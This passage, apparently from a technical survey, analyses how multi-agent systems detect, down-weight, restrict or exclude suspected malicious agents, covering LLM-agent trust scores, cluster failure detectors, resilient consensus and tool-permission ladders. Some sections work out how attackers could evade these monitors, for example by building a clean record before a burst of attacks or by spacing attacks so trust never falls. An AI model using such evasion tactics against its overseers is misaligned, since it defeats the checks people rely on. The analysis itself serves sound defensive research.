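
Li and colleagues illustrate the delay with a run of 100 turns in which a coder mixed 20 attacks with normal work. The coder's score first dropped sharply at turn 7, recovered a little, and dropped again at turn 34. It did not fall below the cut-off until turn 69, when it reached 0.226, so the coder stayed in the team for 62 turns after its first penalty. No single act made trust collapse in this run, although they write that one clearly malicious act can do so.

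The auditor and the jury continued to screen the coder's instructions during those 62 turns. If the attacks were evenly spread, the coder made about 12 in that time, and roughly one would have got through at the average blocking rate. Without this screening, the same delay would have exposed the team to all of them.

### What a missed attack would have to cost

Whether immediate isolation is worth its false positives depends on how much harm a missed attack does. In the experiment it blocked 2.4 percentage points more of the attacks than DynaTrust, but completed 18.4 points fewer of the benign tasks. For every attack there were five benign tasks, so each attack in the mix came with 5 × 0.184, or 0.92, additional failed tasks. In return, immediate isolation stopped 0.024 additional attacks. The two rules break even when a missed attack costs as much as

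0.92 / 0.024 ≈ 38 failed benign tasks

With this mix, isolating agents immediately is a reasonable choice for operators who think a missed attack would do more harm than 38 failed coding tasks. A back door in a payment system could easily do more harm than that.

Real workloads probably contain far fewer attacks than the experiment did. If one task in 1,000 is an attack, immediate isolation causes about 184 of the 999 benign tasks to fail, and the break-even point rises to about 7,700 failed tasks. These figures assume that both rules perform as they did in the experiment. With fewer attacks, however, the system would isolate fewer agents, so the completion rate might recover somewhat.

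These figures are also rough because the 2.4-point gap is small compared with the variation between set-ups, in which DynaTrust blocked from 85% to 99% of attacks. If the true gap were half as large, the break-even point on the original mix would double to about 77 tasks.

The blocking rate also leaves out attacks that the underlying model refused on its own. In one setup, DynaTrust blocked 98.4% of attacks and the model refused another 7.9%, so the two percentages cannot be shares of the same total. If the blocking rate covers only the attacks that the model did not refuse, the break-even point rises from 38 to about 41.

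### Removing agents only when almost everything they send is flagged

The 80% removal rule in *To trust or not to trust*, which covers an agent's last 20 queries, is even slower to remove agents. The paper's system, A-Trust, measures a language model's attention (how strongly each word influences what the model produces next) while the model reads a message. Six small statistical models use these measurements to estimate whether the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. If any estimate exceeds its limit, the system flags and blocks the message.

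The experiments used small teams of agents connected in a chain, in a tree or all to one another. The teams answered physics and general-knowledge questions, solved mathematics problems and wrote code. The rule found all the malicious agents under each of four kinds of attack and removed no honest agents in runs without an attack.

The message detector was much less accurate. It flagged between 6.7% and 9.6% of messages in runs without an attack, and these rates may be too low because they cover only questions that the team answered correctly. If the errors were independent, a one-strike rule would have removed between 75% and 87% of honest agents within 20 messages. A removal rule can therefore have almost no false positives even when its detector makes frequent mistakes.

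However, the test was easy because the attackers attacked persistently. The detector flagged between 77% and 90% of their messages and less than 10% of honest agents' messages, so almost any cut-off between those rates would have separated the two groups. An attacker that misbehaved in one message in ten would be flagged about 15% of the time and would practically never reach 80%.

The perfect detection rate also shows little about how quickly the rule catches attackers. An attacker with 77% of its messages flagged would exceed the 80% limit in only about 29% of windows of 20 messages, assuming one message per query. Over several hundred questions, the rule would almost certainly catch it, but it might take a long time.

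*To trust or not to trust* discusses attackers that build up a good record first, and argues that the accumulated violations would expose even a short burst of attacks. The paper does not test this claim, and the arithmetic contradicts it. After 20 clean messages, an attacker could send 16 harmful ones in a row without exceeding the 80% threshold. If it then behaved well again, the rule would normally never remove it.

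Like DynaTrust, the network relies on blocking individual messages while it waits. One attack rewrites the messages between agents so that the team refuses its tasks. When agents arranged in a chain were given general-knowledge questions, this attack succeeded 90.3% of the time without a defence. Blocking suspicious messages reduced the success rate to 20.8%, and removing the attacker as well reduced it to 1.8%.

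Removal added much less against an attack that corrupts an agent's role description to produce wrong answers. In the same set-up, blocking messages lowered the error rate from 64.4% to 42.3%, and removal lowered it only to 41.5%. The team made errors 36.2% of the time even without an attack, so there was little left for removal to improve.

### What the score itself contributes

DynaTrust differs from immediate isolation in that it keeps a score, waits longer and gathers opinions from other agents. To find out which parts mattered, Li and colleagues ran an ablation study, removing components and measuring the effect. The table gives averages over their 20 combinations of framework and model, so the last row differs slightly from the headline results.

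| Components | Attacks blocked | Benign tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor only | 7.0% | 1.3% |
| Jury only | 40.5% | 14.9% |
| Everything except trust history | 80.2% | 6.6% |
| Everything | 92.3% | 2.4% |

The full system's rate of wrong flags was 12.5 percentage points lower than that of the jury alone. About two thirds of that reduction came before Li and colleagues added the trust history. This is probably because the auditor clears routine instructions before the jury can misjudge them, so the system flags a harmless task only if both find it suspicious.

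The auditor only spares instructions from the jury, so it can't be why blocking rose from 40.5% to 80.2% at the same step. The full system also isolates and replaces agents, which is a more plausible cause. Because this step changed more than one thing, the two-thirds share is only a rough estimate of what a second check contributes.

Trust history reduced wrong flags by another 4.2 points and raised the blocking rate by 12. It evidently helped the system distinguish attackers from honest agents, since greater leniency alone would have let more attacks through. But "trust history" includes a longer memory, a heavy penalty for unsafe acts and different weights for the jurors. Li and colleagues did not test a rule that counts violations over the same period and then gives a yes-or-no verdict, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from using a score and how much came from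 remembering what an agent did earlier.

An older experiment on computer clusters comes closer to isolating the effect of the score. Machines in a cluster send one another regular signals, called heartbeats, to show that they are running. If the heartbeats stop, a failure detector has to determine whether the sender has crashed or is just slow. The traditional detector labels each machine as either trusted or suspected. *On Accrual Failure Detectors* (Défago, Urbán and colleagues, 2004) proposes replacing it with an accrual failure detector, which produces a suspicion level that keeps rising for as long as a crashed machine stays silent.

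Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004), in *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector*, built a detector of this kind. It records when recent heartbeats arrived, estimates how much their timing normally varies, and computes

φ = −log₁₀(probability that the next heartbeat would arrive even later than this)

A monitor that suspects a machine at φ = 1 should be wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 1% at φ = 2 and 0.1% at φ = 3.

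If a machine's heartbeats arrive 100 milliseconds apart on average, with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, φ reaches 1 after 126 milliseconds of silence, 2 after 147 and 3 after 162. If the network becomes erratic and the standard deviation rises to 50 milliseconds, φ doesn't reach 3 until about 255. *Phi Accrual Failure Detector*, in the documentation for the current data platform Hazelcast, describes the same effect: on a slow or unreliable network, a member must stay silent longer before it becomes a suspect.

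Hayashibara and colleagues describe how a coordinator could use φ for a graded response to a worker machine that has gone quiet. When φ passes a low cut-off, the coordinator stops sending the machine new jobs. At a moderate cut-off, it gives the machine's unfinished jobs to other workers, and at a high one, it removes the machine and frees its resources. If the machine is only slow, the early steps do little harm.

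They tested the detector for a week on a connection between Switzerland and Japan, with a heartbeat about every tenth of a second. Neither machine crashed, so every suspicion was a false positive. They then fed the same recorded arrival times to two existing detectors that also adapted to the network but gave yes-or-no answers.

The φ detector and the better of the two rivals had nearly the same trade-off between wrong suspicions and detection time. The φ detector did slightly better when tuned to react fast, and its rival when tuned to be cautious. Replacing a verdict with a score based on the same evidence therefore made little difference to accuracy. The score's advantage is flexibility, because several programs can apply different cut-offs to it, or one program can attach a different response to each cut-off. The experiment did not measure how much harm the three-step response would prevent.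 Some current software doesn't use this flexibility. For example, Apache Pekko's *PhiAccrualFailureDetector*, a component for distributed programs, turns φ back into a verdict by comparing it with one configurable cut-off.

In the test, φ was also badly calibrated at high values. A cut-off of 8 should produce one mistake in 100 million, but single lost heartbeats still caused false suspicions at that level. These false suspicions stopped only as the cut-off rose from 8 to 12. The formula assumes that arrival times follow a bell curve and makes no allowance for lost messages. The network lost about 0.4% of messages, and the longest interruption lasted about two minutes.

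Better evidence may help more than a finer scale. Véron, Marin and colleagues built a failure detector in which machines share their views of one another through a reputation system, and they report that a simple prototype outperformed other adaptive detectors. The prototype pooled observations from several machines, whereas each detector in Hayashibara and colleagues' work used observations from only one.

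### Giving a suspect time to reply

Many large clusters wait and gather more evidence before declaring a machine faulty, without keeping a running score. *Lifeguard* (Dadgar, Phillips and Currey, 2017) describes how this works in SWIM, a protocol that tracks which machines belong to a group and has an intermediate state called "suspect". Each machine regularly sends a short test message to another member. If it gets no reply, it asks several other machines to try. If they fail too, it marks the silent machine as suspect and spreads the news through the group. The suspect can refute the suspicion by announcing that it is alive. If it doesn't do so before a deadline, the group declares it faulty.

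This delay reduces false positives, but Dadgar and colleagues found that many remained because the accuser was sometimes slow. If an overloaded machine doesn't process a healthy neighbour's reply in time, it may accuse the neighbour and then fail to read its denial. In a test with 100 machines, overloading just 4 led to hundreds of false failure reports in which both the reporting machine and the accused were healthy. A healthy machine may then switch repeatedly between "failed" and "alive", and each switch can force the cluster to move work or data.

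Lifeguard, an extension of SWIM, changes the procedure in three ways. Each machine counts signs that it is itself in trouble, such as missing replies from several neighbours, and waits up to nine times as long for responses when the count is high. A machine that tests a suspect must tell it about the suspicion at once, so that it can respond sooner. Finally, the deadline depends on how many other members independently suspect the same machine.

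In a group of 128 machines with the most cautious settings, the deadline starts at about 63 seconds. It drops to 37 seconds if one other member independently suspects the same machine, to 21 if two do and to 10.5 if three do. A member whose suspicion no one else shares must therefore wait the full 63 seconds, while a machine that several others can't reach gets no more time than it would under ordinary SWIM.

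Dadgar and colleagues tested Lifeguard on 128 copies of the software and paused up to 32 of them at a time for up to 33 seconds. Each report that a healthy copy had failed counted as one false positive.

| | SWIM | Lifeguard |
|---|---|---|
| All false positives | 339,002 | 5,193 |
| False positives reported by healthy members | 1,326 | 25 |
| Median time to first detection | 12.44 s | 12.45 s |
| 99th percentile of detection time | 16.96 s | 17.90 s |

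Lifeguard removed more than 98% of the false positives and left the typical detection time almost unchanged, though the slowest 1% of detections took about a second longer. The variable deadline contributed most. When Dadgar and colleagues added only that change to SWIM, false positives fell to 3% of their original number. The variable deadline adds little delay because several healthy members quickly suspect a machine that has really stopped, which brings the deadline down to its minimum.

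An operator can also trade part of the improvement for faster failure detection. With the fastest settings in the test, the median detection time fell by 47%, to about 6.6 seconds, and healthy members still reported 69% fewer false positives than under SWIM. Total false positives, including those from the paused machines, fell by less than 2%, so these settings keep most of the benefit for healthy accusers and almost none for slow ones.

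Dadgar and colleagues work for HashiCorp, the company that makes the software, and they simulated slowness for this comparison by pausing messages. Their results also concern accidental failures rather than attacks. In SWIM, a suspect can clear itself by replying, because a crashed machine can't reply. But a malicious coding agent can deny an accusation as easily as an honest one, so a team of language-model agents would need other evidence to clear a suspect, such as a test of the disputed code.

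Checking the accuser's own condition carries over more easily. If the coding team's reviewer suddenly starts flagging everyone's work, it may itself be faulty, and the team should wait longer before acting on its complaints. Requiring confirmation from other members can also help if their judgements are independent. Three jurors that run on the same model may all misread the same harmless instruction, and shortening the deadline because they agree would then speed up a wrongful exclusion.

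## When agents pool their answers, is it better to give a suspect less weight or to remove it?

Suppose five agents each estimate how many hours a job will take, and the team uses the average. Four of them report 10 and a suspect agent reports 50. The plain average is 18. If the team gives the suspect a quarter of the normal weight, the answer is

(4 × 10 + 0.25 × 50) / 4.25 ≈ 12.35

and if it removes the suspect, the answer is 10.

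If the suspect is lying, removal is clearly best. A suspect with a quarter weight still moves the answer by one hour for every 17 hours it adds to its estimate, so it could bring the average to 50 hours by reporting 690 hours. Any fixed weight above zero has this weakness, because the suspect can make up for a smaller weight with a bigger lie. The team can limit the damage by capping the values it accepts. If it rejects estimates above 50 hours, the suspect can't push the answer past 12.35 hours.

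The suspect may instead be honest and right, for instance because it noticed a problem that the others missed. If the job takes 50 hours, a pooled estimate of 12.35 is hardly better than one of 10. Giving a lone dissenter less weight loses nearly as much information as removing it, and the team would do better to ask the dissenter for its reasons.

Reducing a suspect's weight is more useful when honest agents make random errors of similar size. The last column of the table gives the variance of the team's answer (its average squared error) as a share of the variance of a single estimate, assuming all five agents are honest.

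| Suspect's weight | Answer if it reports 50 | Variance if it is honest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 12.35 | 22.5% |
| 0 | 10 | 25% |

Giving the fifth agent a quarter of the normal weight keeps about half of the accuracy it would add at full weight. If the agent is lying, this also cuts its influence by 71%, because its share of the average falls from 1/5 to 1/17. As shown earlier, a middle step is worth having when it removes a larger share of the harm than of the useful work, and a quarter weight does so here.

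### What changes when agents average repeatedly

In many networks, the agents calculate the average themselves, without a central program. Each agent repeatedly replaces its value with an average of its own and its neighbours' values until all the agents agree. Engineers call this consensus, and teams of robots can use it to agree on a direction, a speed or a meeting point.

A small fixed weight is much more dangerous when agents pool their answers repeatedly. Suppose the four honest agents give the suspect a quarter weight in every round, and the suspect reports 50 every time. The honest agents move to 12.35 in the first round, and each further round closes 1/17 of the remaining gap to 50. They pass 30 after 12 rounds and reach 46 after 38. The cap doesn't help, because 50 is an acceptable value.

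The suspect's weight therefore has to shrink quickly. If its share of the average starts at 1/17 and halves every round, the honest agents settle at about 14.5. If the share falls only to 1/34 in the second round, 1/51 in the third and so on, they still end up at 50, although getting halfway there takes about 70,000 rounds.

One widely used method, Weighted-Mean Subsequence Reduced (W-MSR), filters out extreme values without judging the agents that sent them. The operator sets F, the number of malicious neighbours each agent should be able to withstand. In every round, an agent discards up to F of the highest values above its own and up to F of the lowest values below its own, then averages the rest with its own value. With F = 1, an agent at 9 that receives 8, 11, 12 and 50 discards 8 and 50, then averages 9, 11 and 12 and moves to about 10.7. If the suspect that sent 50 reported 11.9 instead,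 the agent would count that value and discard the honest 12. The suspect can therefore shift the group within the range of honest values, but not outside it.

W-MSR keeps no record of who sent what, so a neighbour whose value an agent discards in one round counts fully in the next if its new value is in line with the others. The method never permanently excludes an agent, but it discards an honest agent's correct value for as long as that value is unusual.

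W-MSR also needs a dense network. Ballotta and Yemini (2024), in *The Role of Confidence for Trust-based Resilient Consensus (Extended Version)*, point out that its guarantee depends on r-robustness, a demanding condition on the links between agents that is impractical to check in large networks. If the network doesn't meet this condition, W-MSR may fail to produce agreement.

### Keeping or dropping neighbours on a running sum

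According to a classical result, methods that use only the reported values can guarantee agreement among honest agents only if the malicious ones number less than half of the network's connectivity, which is the number of separate routes between any two agents. Yemini, Nedić and colleagues (2021) get around this limit in *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems* by using evidence that does not come from the values.

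The main example is a Sybil attack on a team of robots, in which one physical device pretends to be many agents. A receiver can measure how strongly a radio signal arrives from each direction. Signals from the same device have very similar profiles, whatever names the device uses. The receiver compares these profiles to give each message a trust observation, a number between 0 and 1 that tends to be high for real agents and low for invented ones. An honest robot that reports 50 therefore doesn't become suspect merely for disagreeing with the rest.

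Each agent keeps a running sum for each neighbour, to which it adds every observation of that neighbour minus ½. If the sum is zero or more, the agent includes the neighbour's value in its next average, and if the sum is negative, it ignores the value. Observations of 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6 give sums of 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and 0, so the agent includes the neighbour after the first two observations, ignores it after the third and includes it again after the fourth.

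The receiver thus gives each neighbour a graded score but either includes its value or drops it. All trusted neighbours get equal weight, however high their sums are. A second setting, κ, limits how much weight each can have. With κ = 10, an agent that trusts three neighbours gives each of them 10% of the weight and its own value 70%. Dropping a neighbour is less final than exclusion usually is, because the receiver still receives its messages and continues to collect evidence about it.

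Mistakes become rare as observations accumulate. If a neighbour's observations are on average a distance d from ½, on the correct side, the probability of misjudging it after n observations is at most

e^(−2nd²)

If honest neighbours average 0.7 (d = 0.2), this limit is 1.8% after 50 observations and 0.03% after 100. If they average 0.55, it is still 61% after 100 observations and 0.7% after 1,000.

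These probabilities shrink fast enough that their sum over all future rounds is finite, so each agent makes only a finite number of mistakes. From some round onwards, every honest agent ignores all its malicious neighbours and listens to all its honest ones, and the group then converges however many malicious agents there are. But the agents can't tell when they have reached that round, and any influence the attackers had before then remains in the result.

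Yemini and colleagues therefore let the agents watch one another for a number of rounds, T₀, before they start to average. The possible error in the final value shrinks exponentially as T₀ increases, but it grows in proportion to the largest value the network accepts, so the guarantee needs a cap on those values, as the five-agent example did.

The proof rests on several further assumptions:

- The honest agents form a connected network among themselves, and the links don't change.
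- Observations average above ½ for honest neighbours and below ½ for malicious ones, and these averages stay constant.
- Observations are independent of one another, across rounds and across pairs of agents.

Yemini and colleagues acknowledge that independence may fail if the robots and their surroundings are perfectly still, because the radio signals then reflect the same way every time.

The simulations tested the method with 15 honest agents and up to 30 malicious ones, and each malicious agent was linked to every honest one. Under the classical limit, this network could tolerate at most two attackers. The observations averaged 0.55 for honest agents and 0.45 for malicious ones, so a single observation was very weak evidence of whether an agent was honest. In one attack, all malicious agents reported the highest permitted value. In the other, they reported values close to the honest agents'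 average and shifted it slightly in one direction, which is harder for methods that reject outliers to detect.

When the agents waited 100 rounds, the final value was close to the correct one even with 30 attackers, and after a wait of 150 rounds the error was negligible in every set-up. The general formula would require a wait of nearly 3,000 rounds to guarantee at most a 5% chance of any later misjudgement with 30 attackers, because it assumes nothing about how widely the observations scatter. In the noisiest set-up, where honest observations ranged evenly from 0.25 to 0.85, a normal approximation gives a 0.2% chance of misjudging a given neighbour after 100 observations. With 450 pairs of honest and malicious agents, we would expect about one malicious neighbour to be wrongly trusted. After 150 observations, the expected number is below 0.1, which fits the simulated results.

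The simulated observations were random numbers generated to satisfy the assumptions. The experiment therefore supports the method of combining evidence, but it did not test how well a real detector would separate honest agents from malicious ones.

### Starting cautiously instead of waiting

The waiting time is awkward to choose if nobody knows in advance how many rounds the agents will have. Ballotta and Yemini replace it with a gradual transition. In each round, an agent's new value is

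λ × its own starting value + (1 − λ) × the average over itself and its trusted neighbours

where λ starts high and decays exponentially. An agent that began at 10 and calculates an average of 18 moves only to 10.8 in the first round if λ is 0.9. Later, when it has more evidence about its neighbours, it relies on them almost completely.

This makes the response graded over time, but not between neighbours. An agent still ignores any neighbour with a negative sum and treats all the others equally, but it relies less on the whole group while it is unsure whom to trust.

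Ballotta and Yemini simulated a sparse network of 50 honest and 10 malicious agents for 1,000 rounds, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. The malicious agents reported values close to twice the correct answer. When the observations were informative, averaging 0.7 for honest agents and 0.3 for malicious ones, the error was smallest when λ decayed at a rate of 5% per round. When the averages were 0.55 and 0.45, the best rate was 1%. After 50 rounds, λ would fall from 0.9 to about 0.07 at the faster rate and to 0.55 at the slower one.

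Slower decay always reduced the attackers' influence, but agents that keep relying on their starting values for too long distort the final average even if all their neighbours are honest. The best decay rate therefore depends on how long it takes to classify the neighbours, which the operator has to estimate.

Earlier work by some of the same researchers kept λ constant, which limits the damage even if the agents never identify the attacker. Suppose the four honest agents from the opening example always put half the weight on their starting value of 10, and in the other half give the suspect a quarter of the weight they give each honest agent. They settle at about 12.2, whereas without the fixed weight on their starting value they would drift to 50. However, agents with different starting values never fully agree. If two of them begin at 8 and 12 and hear the same values in every round, they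 finish 2 apart.

### Attackers that behave well most of the time

A fixed cut-off at ½ works only if malicious agents' observations average below ½. Suppose honest messages produce an average observation of 0.65 and attacks produce 0.3. An agent that attacks in one round out of five then averages 0.58, so its sum keeps rising instead of falling below zero. With these numbers, an agent can attack in up to about 43% of rounds without losing its neighbours' trust in the long run.

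Aydın, Akgün and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Resilient Consensus under Intermittent Faulty and Malicious Transmissions*, replace the fixed cut-off with a comparison. Each agent finds the neighbour with the highest sum and drops every neighbour that trails it by more than an allowance of

ξ × n^γ

where n is the number of observations, ξ is a positive constant and γ lies between 0.5 and 1. The range for γ follows from how the gaps grow. Between two honest neighbours, the gap comes only from chance and grows roughly with the square root of n. Between an honest neighbour and an attacker, it grows in proportion to n. An allowance that grows at a rate between the two eventually separates them.

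Their simulations used ξ = 0.15 and γ = 0.7. With these settings, the expected gap for the attacker in the example above exceeds the allowance after about 13 messages. An agent that attacks in one round out of 20 would stay within the allowance for about 1,300 messages.

The simulated networks had 10 honest agents and 15 attackers, and the honest agents watched for 60 rounds before averaging. They reached agreement in every run, but their distance from the correct value depended mostly on how often the attackers revealed themselves. Attackers that did so in 20% of rounds caused larger errors than those that did so in 80%. At the higher rate, the honest agents identified the attackers quickly, and most of the remaining error came from honest agents excluding one another.

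Comparing agents with the best one catches occasional attackers, but it has the considerable side effect of excluding honest agents. Honest observations in these simulations were spread evenly between 0.3 and 1. By a normal approximation, the chance that one honest neighbour trails another by more than the allowance is about 12% after 60 observations and still about 2% after 1,000. It eventually falls to zero only if all honest agents have the same average, as Aydın and colleagues assume. An honest neighbour with a slightly worse radio link and an average of 0.60 instead of 0.65 would be expected to fall outside the allowance after about 39 messages and stay outside it. The fixed cut-off would have kept this agent, since 0.60 is above ½.

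*Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks* (Akgün, Aydın and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to attackers that decide when to attack based on their own past actions. The comparison still identifies them, provided they attack often enough for the expected gap to outgrow the allowance.

Under this condition, an attacker can keep its neighbours' trust by spacing out its attacks. If the total number of attacks grows only with the square root of time, the allowance grows faster than the gap, and the neighbours will keep trusting the agent in the long run. After 10,000 messages, it would have attacked about 100 times. If each attack moved the group 1/17 of the remaining distance to the attacker's value, as in the earlier example, 12 attacks would be enough to move it halfway. The network would have to limit what a trusted neighbour can do, because the agent's trust record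 alone would never justify dropping it.

### Votes and messages in teams of language-model agents

Language-model agents usually vote on an answer, or one agent reads what the others have written and writes the result. They seldom average numbers, so reducing a suspect's weight has different effects than it would in an average.

When agents vote, reducing a suspect's weight sometimes has no effect. Suppose the other four members of the coding team have equal votes on whether to merge a change. If they split two against two, the second coder decides the outcome, whether its vote counts as a full vote or a quarter of one. If they split three to one, it can't change the outcome with either weight. Only removing its vote has an effect, and the team then needs another way to break ties. With five other voters, a reduced weight matters because the second coder can no longer turn a vote of three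 to two into a tie.

Small weights also add up. Seven suspects with a trust score of 0.3 each have a combined weight of 2.1 and outvote two honest agents with a score of 0.9 each, whose combined weight is 1.8. A rule that drops every agent below 0.5 would leave the decision to the two honest agents. The credibility-scoring design described at the start lets discredited agents keep answering with less influence, so it can withstand a malicious majority only if the honest agents' scores end up far enough above the malicious agents' scores to make up for being outnumbered.

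For yes-or-no questions on which agents err independently, the best weight for an agent that is right with probability p is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), rather than the score itself. An agent that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, and one that does no better than a coin toss gets zero, so the formula removes useless voters without a separate rule for exclusion. An agent that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, which makes its "yes" count as evidence for "no". If the agent may be an attacker, setting negative weights to zero is safer, because an attacker could learn to tell the truth whenever it wanted the team to believe the opposite.

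None of this limits a suspect's ability to persuade other agents. If the second coder's vote has zero weight but the other four read its argument before voting, it may still change their votes. An operator can multiply a number by 0.25, but can't make a language model give a paragraph a quarter of its normal influence with the same precision. Limiting persuasion requires blocking or checking individual messages, as A-Trust does, or cutting the links that carry them.

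Cutting the link between two agents ends their direct contact, but it can leave a suspect connected to the rest of the team. For example, the second coder might lose its link to the tester, which runs code, but keep its link to the planner. It could then still contribute, and the planner could watch how it behaved.

The evidence about which agents to trust is also weaker for language-model agents than for the robot networks. A robot's radio profile does not depend on the value the robot reports, but a system that judges language-model agents by their messages may treat disagreement as a sign of malice. Judgements that all come from one model also lack the independence that the robots' running sum relies on.

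### When a falling weight ends in exclusion

Yemini and colleagues did not test using the same observations to weight agents in proportion to trust, but a rough calculation shows the difference. Suppose 15 honest agents report −1 and 30 malicious ones report 5, and trust scores have settled at the simulated averages of 0.55 for honest agents and 0.45 for malicious ones.

| Rule | Result of a single average |
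|---|---|
| Equal weights | 3.0 |
| Weights in proportion to trust | 2.7 |
| Drop every agent below 0.5 | −1.0 |

Proportional weights barely help here. More evidence makes it almost certain which agents are malicious, but their scores and weights stay at 0.45. If the agents averaged repeatedly, the malicious ones would pull the result all the way to 5.

The outcome is different if the weight is the probability that an agent is honest. The auditor in the earlier example flags 40% of a malicious agent's messages and 10% of an honest agent's, in a network where 2% of agents are malicious. If a malicious agent is flagged at a steady 40%, its weight starts at 98%, falls below 50% after 13 messages and below 1% after 28. Over all rounds, the agent has about as much influence as 13 full votes, which is about what it would have had if it were removed once the probability of malice passed 50%.

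Given the same evidence, the gradual and abrupt rules can give an attacker almost the same total influence, and both eventually exclude it. But the gradual rule is more lenient toward an honest agent that is flagged by chance. After three flags in a row, the probability of malice is 57%, so the abrupt rule removes the agent, while the gradual rule leaves it with a weight of 43%. That advantage disappears if the network keeps collecting evidence about removed agents and readmits them when their record improves, as the robots do.

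A suspect agent's weight doesn't always fall to zero, and one reason is that the evidence can be mixed. If the auditor flags about 23% of an agent's messages, which could happen with a faulty agent, the effects of flagged and clean messages cancel out on average, and the weight moves up and down without settling.

Another reason is forgetting. With a factor of 0.9, which limits the evidence to ten messages' worth, the malicious agent in the example would keep a weight of about 69%, however long it attacked. That weight would let it take over the result in a network that averages repeatedly, so an operator who uses forgetting also needs a cut-off, a limit on each agent's influence, or an anchor like Ballotta and Yemini's.

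Exclusion is less necessary when each task starts afresh and the network caps the values it accepts. In the opening example, a suspect with a quarter weight can add at most 2.35 hours to an estimate, and the error does not carry over to the next job. An operator who can tolerate an error of that size could keep the agent at a quarter weight indefinitely.

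## How can an agent's authority be cut back in steps?

A network can give less weight to a suspect agent's estimates, but it can't partly carry out an action such as a payment. When agents act through tools, a graded response therefore has to limit their permissions, which determine what tools they may call, on which data, and with whose approval. Many designs group permissions into ordered authority levels and move a suspect agent down level by level.

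### Three anomalies to the sandbox

AgentCap, the software layer that checks each tool call before it runs, has one of the simplest rules for updating trust scores. An agent starts with a score of 0.8. Each anomaly multiplies the score by 0.7, and each normal outcome raises it by 1% of the gap between the score and 1. An anomaly is either a request that AgentCap refuses or a completed call that the surrounding software labels abnormal.

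| Anomalies in a row | Score | What the agent loses | Normal outcomes needed to return to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | Only permissions that require a higher score | 79 |
| 2 | 0.39 | Write access | 111 |
| 3 | 0.27 | Everything (sandbox) | 129 |

Individual permissions can have their own minimum score. In a sample banking policy from Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, an agent starts with a score of 0.8 and needs at least 0.8 to send money. A single anomaly therefore stops it from sending money until it has completed 79 normal actions.

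The rule can also turn one false alarm into three anomalies, because a refusal counts as an anomaly. If an agent with a score of 0.56 tries twice to pay a bill, the two refusals lower its score to 0.39 and then 0.27, which puts it in the sandbox. AgentCap tells the agent why it refused, so a well-built agent might stop asking, but one that retries failed calls would lock itself out.

Honest agents also lose trust gradually if the system occasionally misjudges them. If a share q of an honest agent's actions count as anomalies by mistake, and we ignore the effect of the restrictions themselves, its score averages

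0.01(1 − q) / (0.01 + 0.29q)

in the long run. That is 0.77 when q is 1%, 0.62 when it is 2%, and 0.39 when it is 5%. Even at 1%, the average is slightly too low for sending money under the sample policy. At 5%, an agent with an error on exactly every twentieth action would enter the sandbox at the seventh error, after 140 actions. A ladder of restrictions thus produces false positives of its own, although the early ones cost less than exclusion.

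Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested 23 combinations of settings, which took between 1 and 10 anomalies to sandbox an agent. The one legitimate request in each trial always went through. Varying the recovery rate from 0.5% to 5% made no difference to the number of anomalies needed. The recovery rate matters much more for an honest agent with occasional errors, which these trials did not cover. At an error rate of 5%, raising the recovery rate from 1% to 5% would lift the agent's average score from 0.39 to 0.76. It would lift the score of an attacker that misbehaves in 5% of its actions by the same amount.

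The 129 normal outcomes in the last row of the table are hypothetical, because a sandboxed agent can't produce any. AgentCap issues a short-lived token for each approved action, but never to a sandboxed agent. Without tokens the agent can't complete a call, so it can't earn trust, and every request it makes lowers its score further. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao describe no procedure for releasing it. The last step is therefore exclusion until an operator intervenes. An agent that has lost only its write access can still gain trust by reading data.

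### Slowing, isolating, suspending, terminating

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, present AEGIS, a prototype for agents on supercomputers that many research groups share. Each agent gets a profile of what its task allows, such as which files it may open, which network addresses it may contact and how much data it may send. AEGIS compares the agent's behaviour with this profile once a second and grades any violation by severity:

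- For a minor violation, it limits the agent's processor time and memory.
- For a moderate one, it cuts the agent off from shared storage.
- For a severe one, it suspends the agent's job.
- For a critical one, it ends the job and revokes the agent's credentials.

This graded response doesn't use a trust score, so the system can terminate an agent immediately even if it has a long clean record. That is useful against attacks that hijack a previously honest agent.

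The gentler steps may not stop an attacker. Limiting processor time helps against an honest agent stuck in a loop, but it may not prevent password theft, which takes very little computing. In tests on a real machine, the attacks had sent between 50 and 519 bytes by the time AEGIS detected them, and a password fits easily into 50 bytes. Cutting off storage stops the agent from reading more files but not from sending what it has already read. Suspension stops both, and it is easier to undo than termination because the job's state survives.

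AEGIS detected all four types of attack in each of three trials, typically after half a second. It raised no alerts during 42 harmless actions. This is encouraging but weak evidence that false positives are rare, since a detector that wrongly flagged 7% of harmless actions would have about a 5% chance of passing the same test, if its errors were independent. The experiments measured only detection, so they don't show how much harm each of the four steps prevents or how much honest work it disrupts.

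### Asking for more evidence before restricting

Google is pursuing a different kind of middle step. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes a security architecture that decides on each action by people and agents inside a company. It can allow the action, deny it or issue a "challenge", which may require a user to explain a request, touch a physical security key, take a selfie or get a manager's approval.

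Unlike a restriction, a challenge provides new evidence through the agent's response. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of honest requests pass a challenge and 20% of malicious ones do. In the earlier network of 100 agents, one flag raised the probability that an agent was malicious to 7.5%. Passing the challenge would reduce it to 1.7%, and failing would raise it to about 57%. A challenge usually delays an honest agent only briefly.

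However, most of these challenges test the agent's user. In one of Valente and Zalewski's examples, a sales agent requests a confidential strategy document that has nothing to do with its user's work. The user must confirm that the request was intended and then get approval from the team that owns the document. This works if the user notices that something is wrong, but a user who confirms every request without reading it would also confirm those of a hijacked agent.

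If the user fails the challenges and a slower analysis confirms the suspicion, the system applies a "containment", which removes some or all of the user's access. The system can strengthen or weaken a containment as evidence arrives. A user can lift some containments by passing a challenge, while for others the security team may first interview the user and their manager. In the sales example, the containment applies to the user, so an innocent employee could lose access because of a false positive about an agent.

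Valente and Zalewski write that Google is still developing and deploying the system. They report no measurements of how often it challenges or contains honest users.

### Scores that fall when nothing happens

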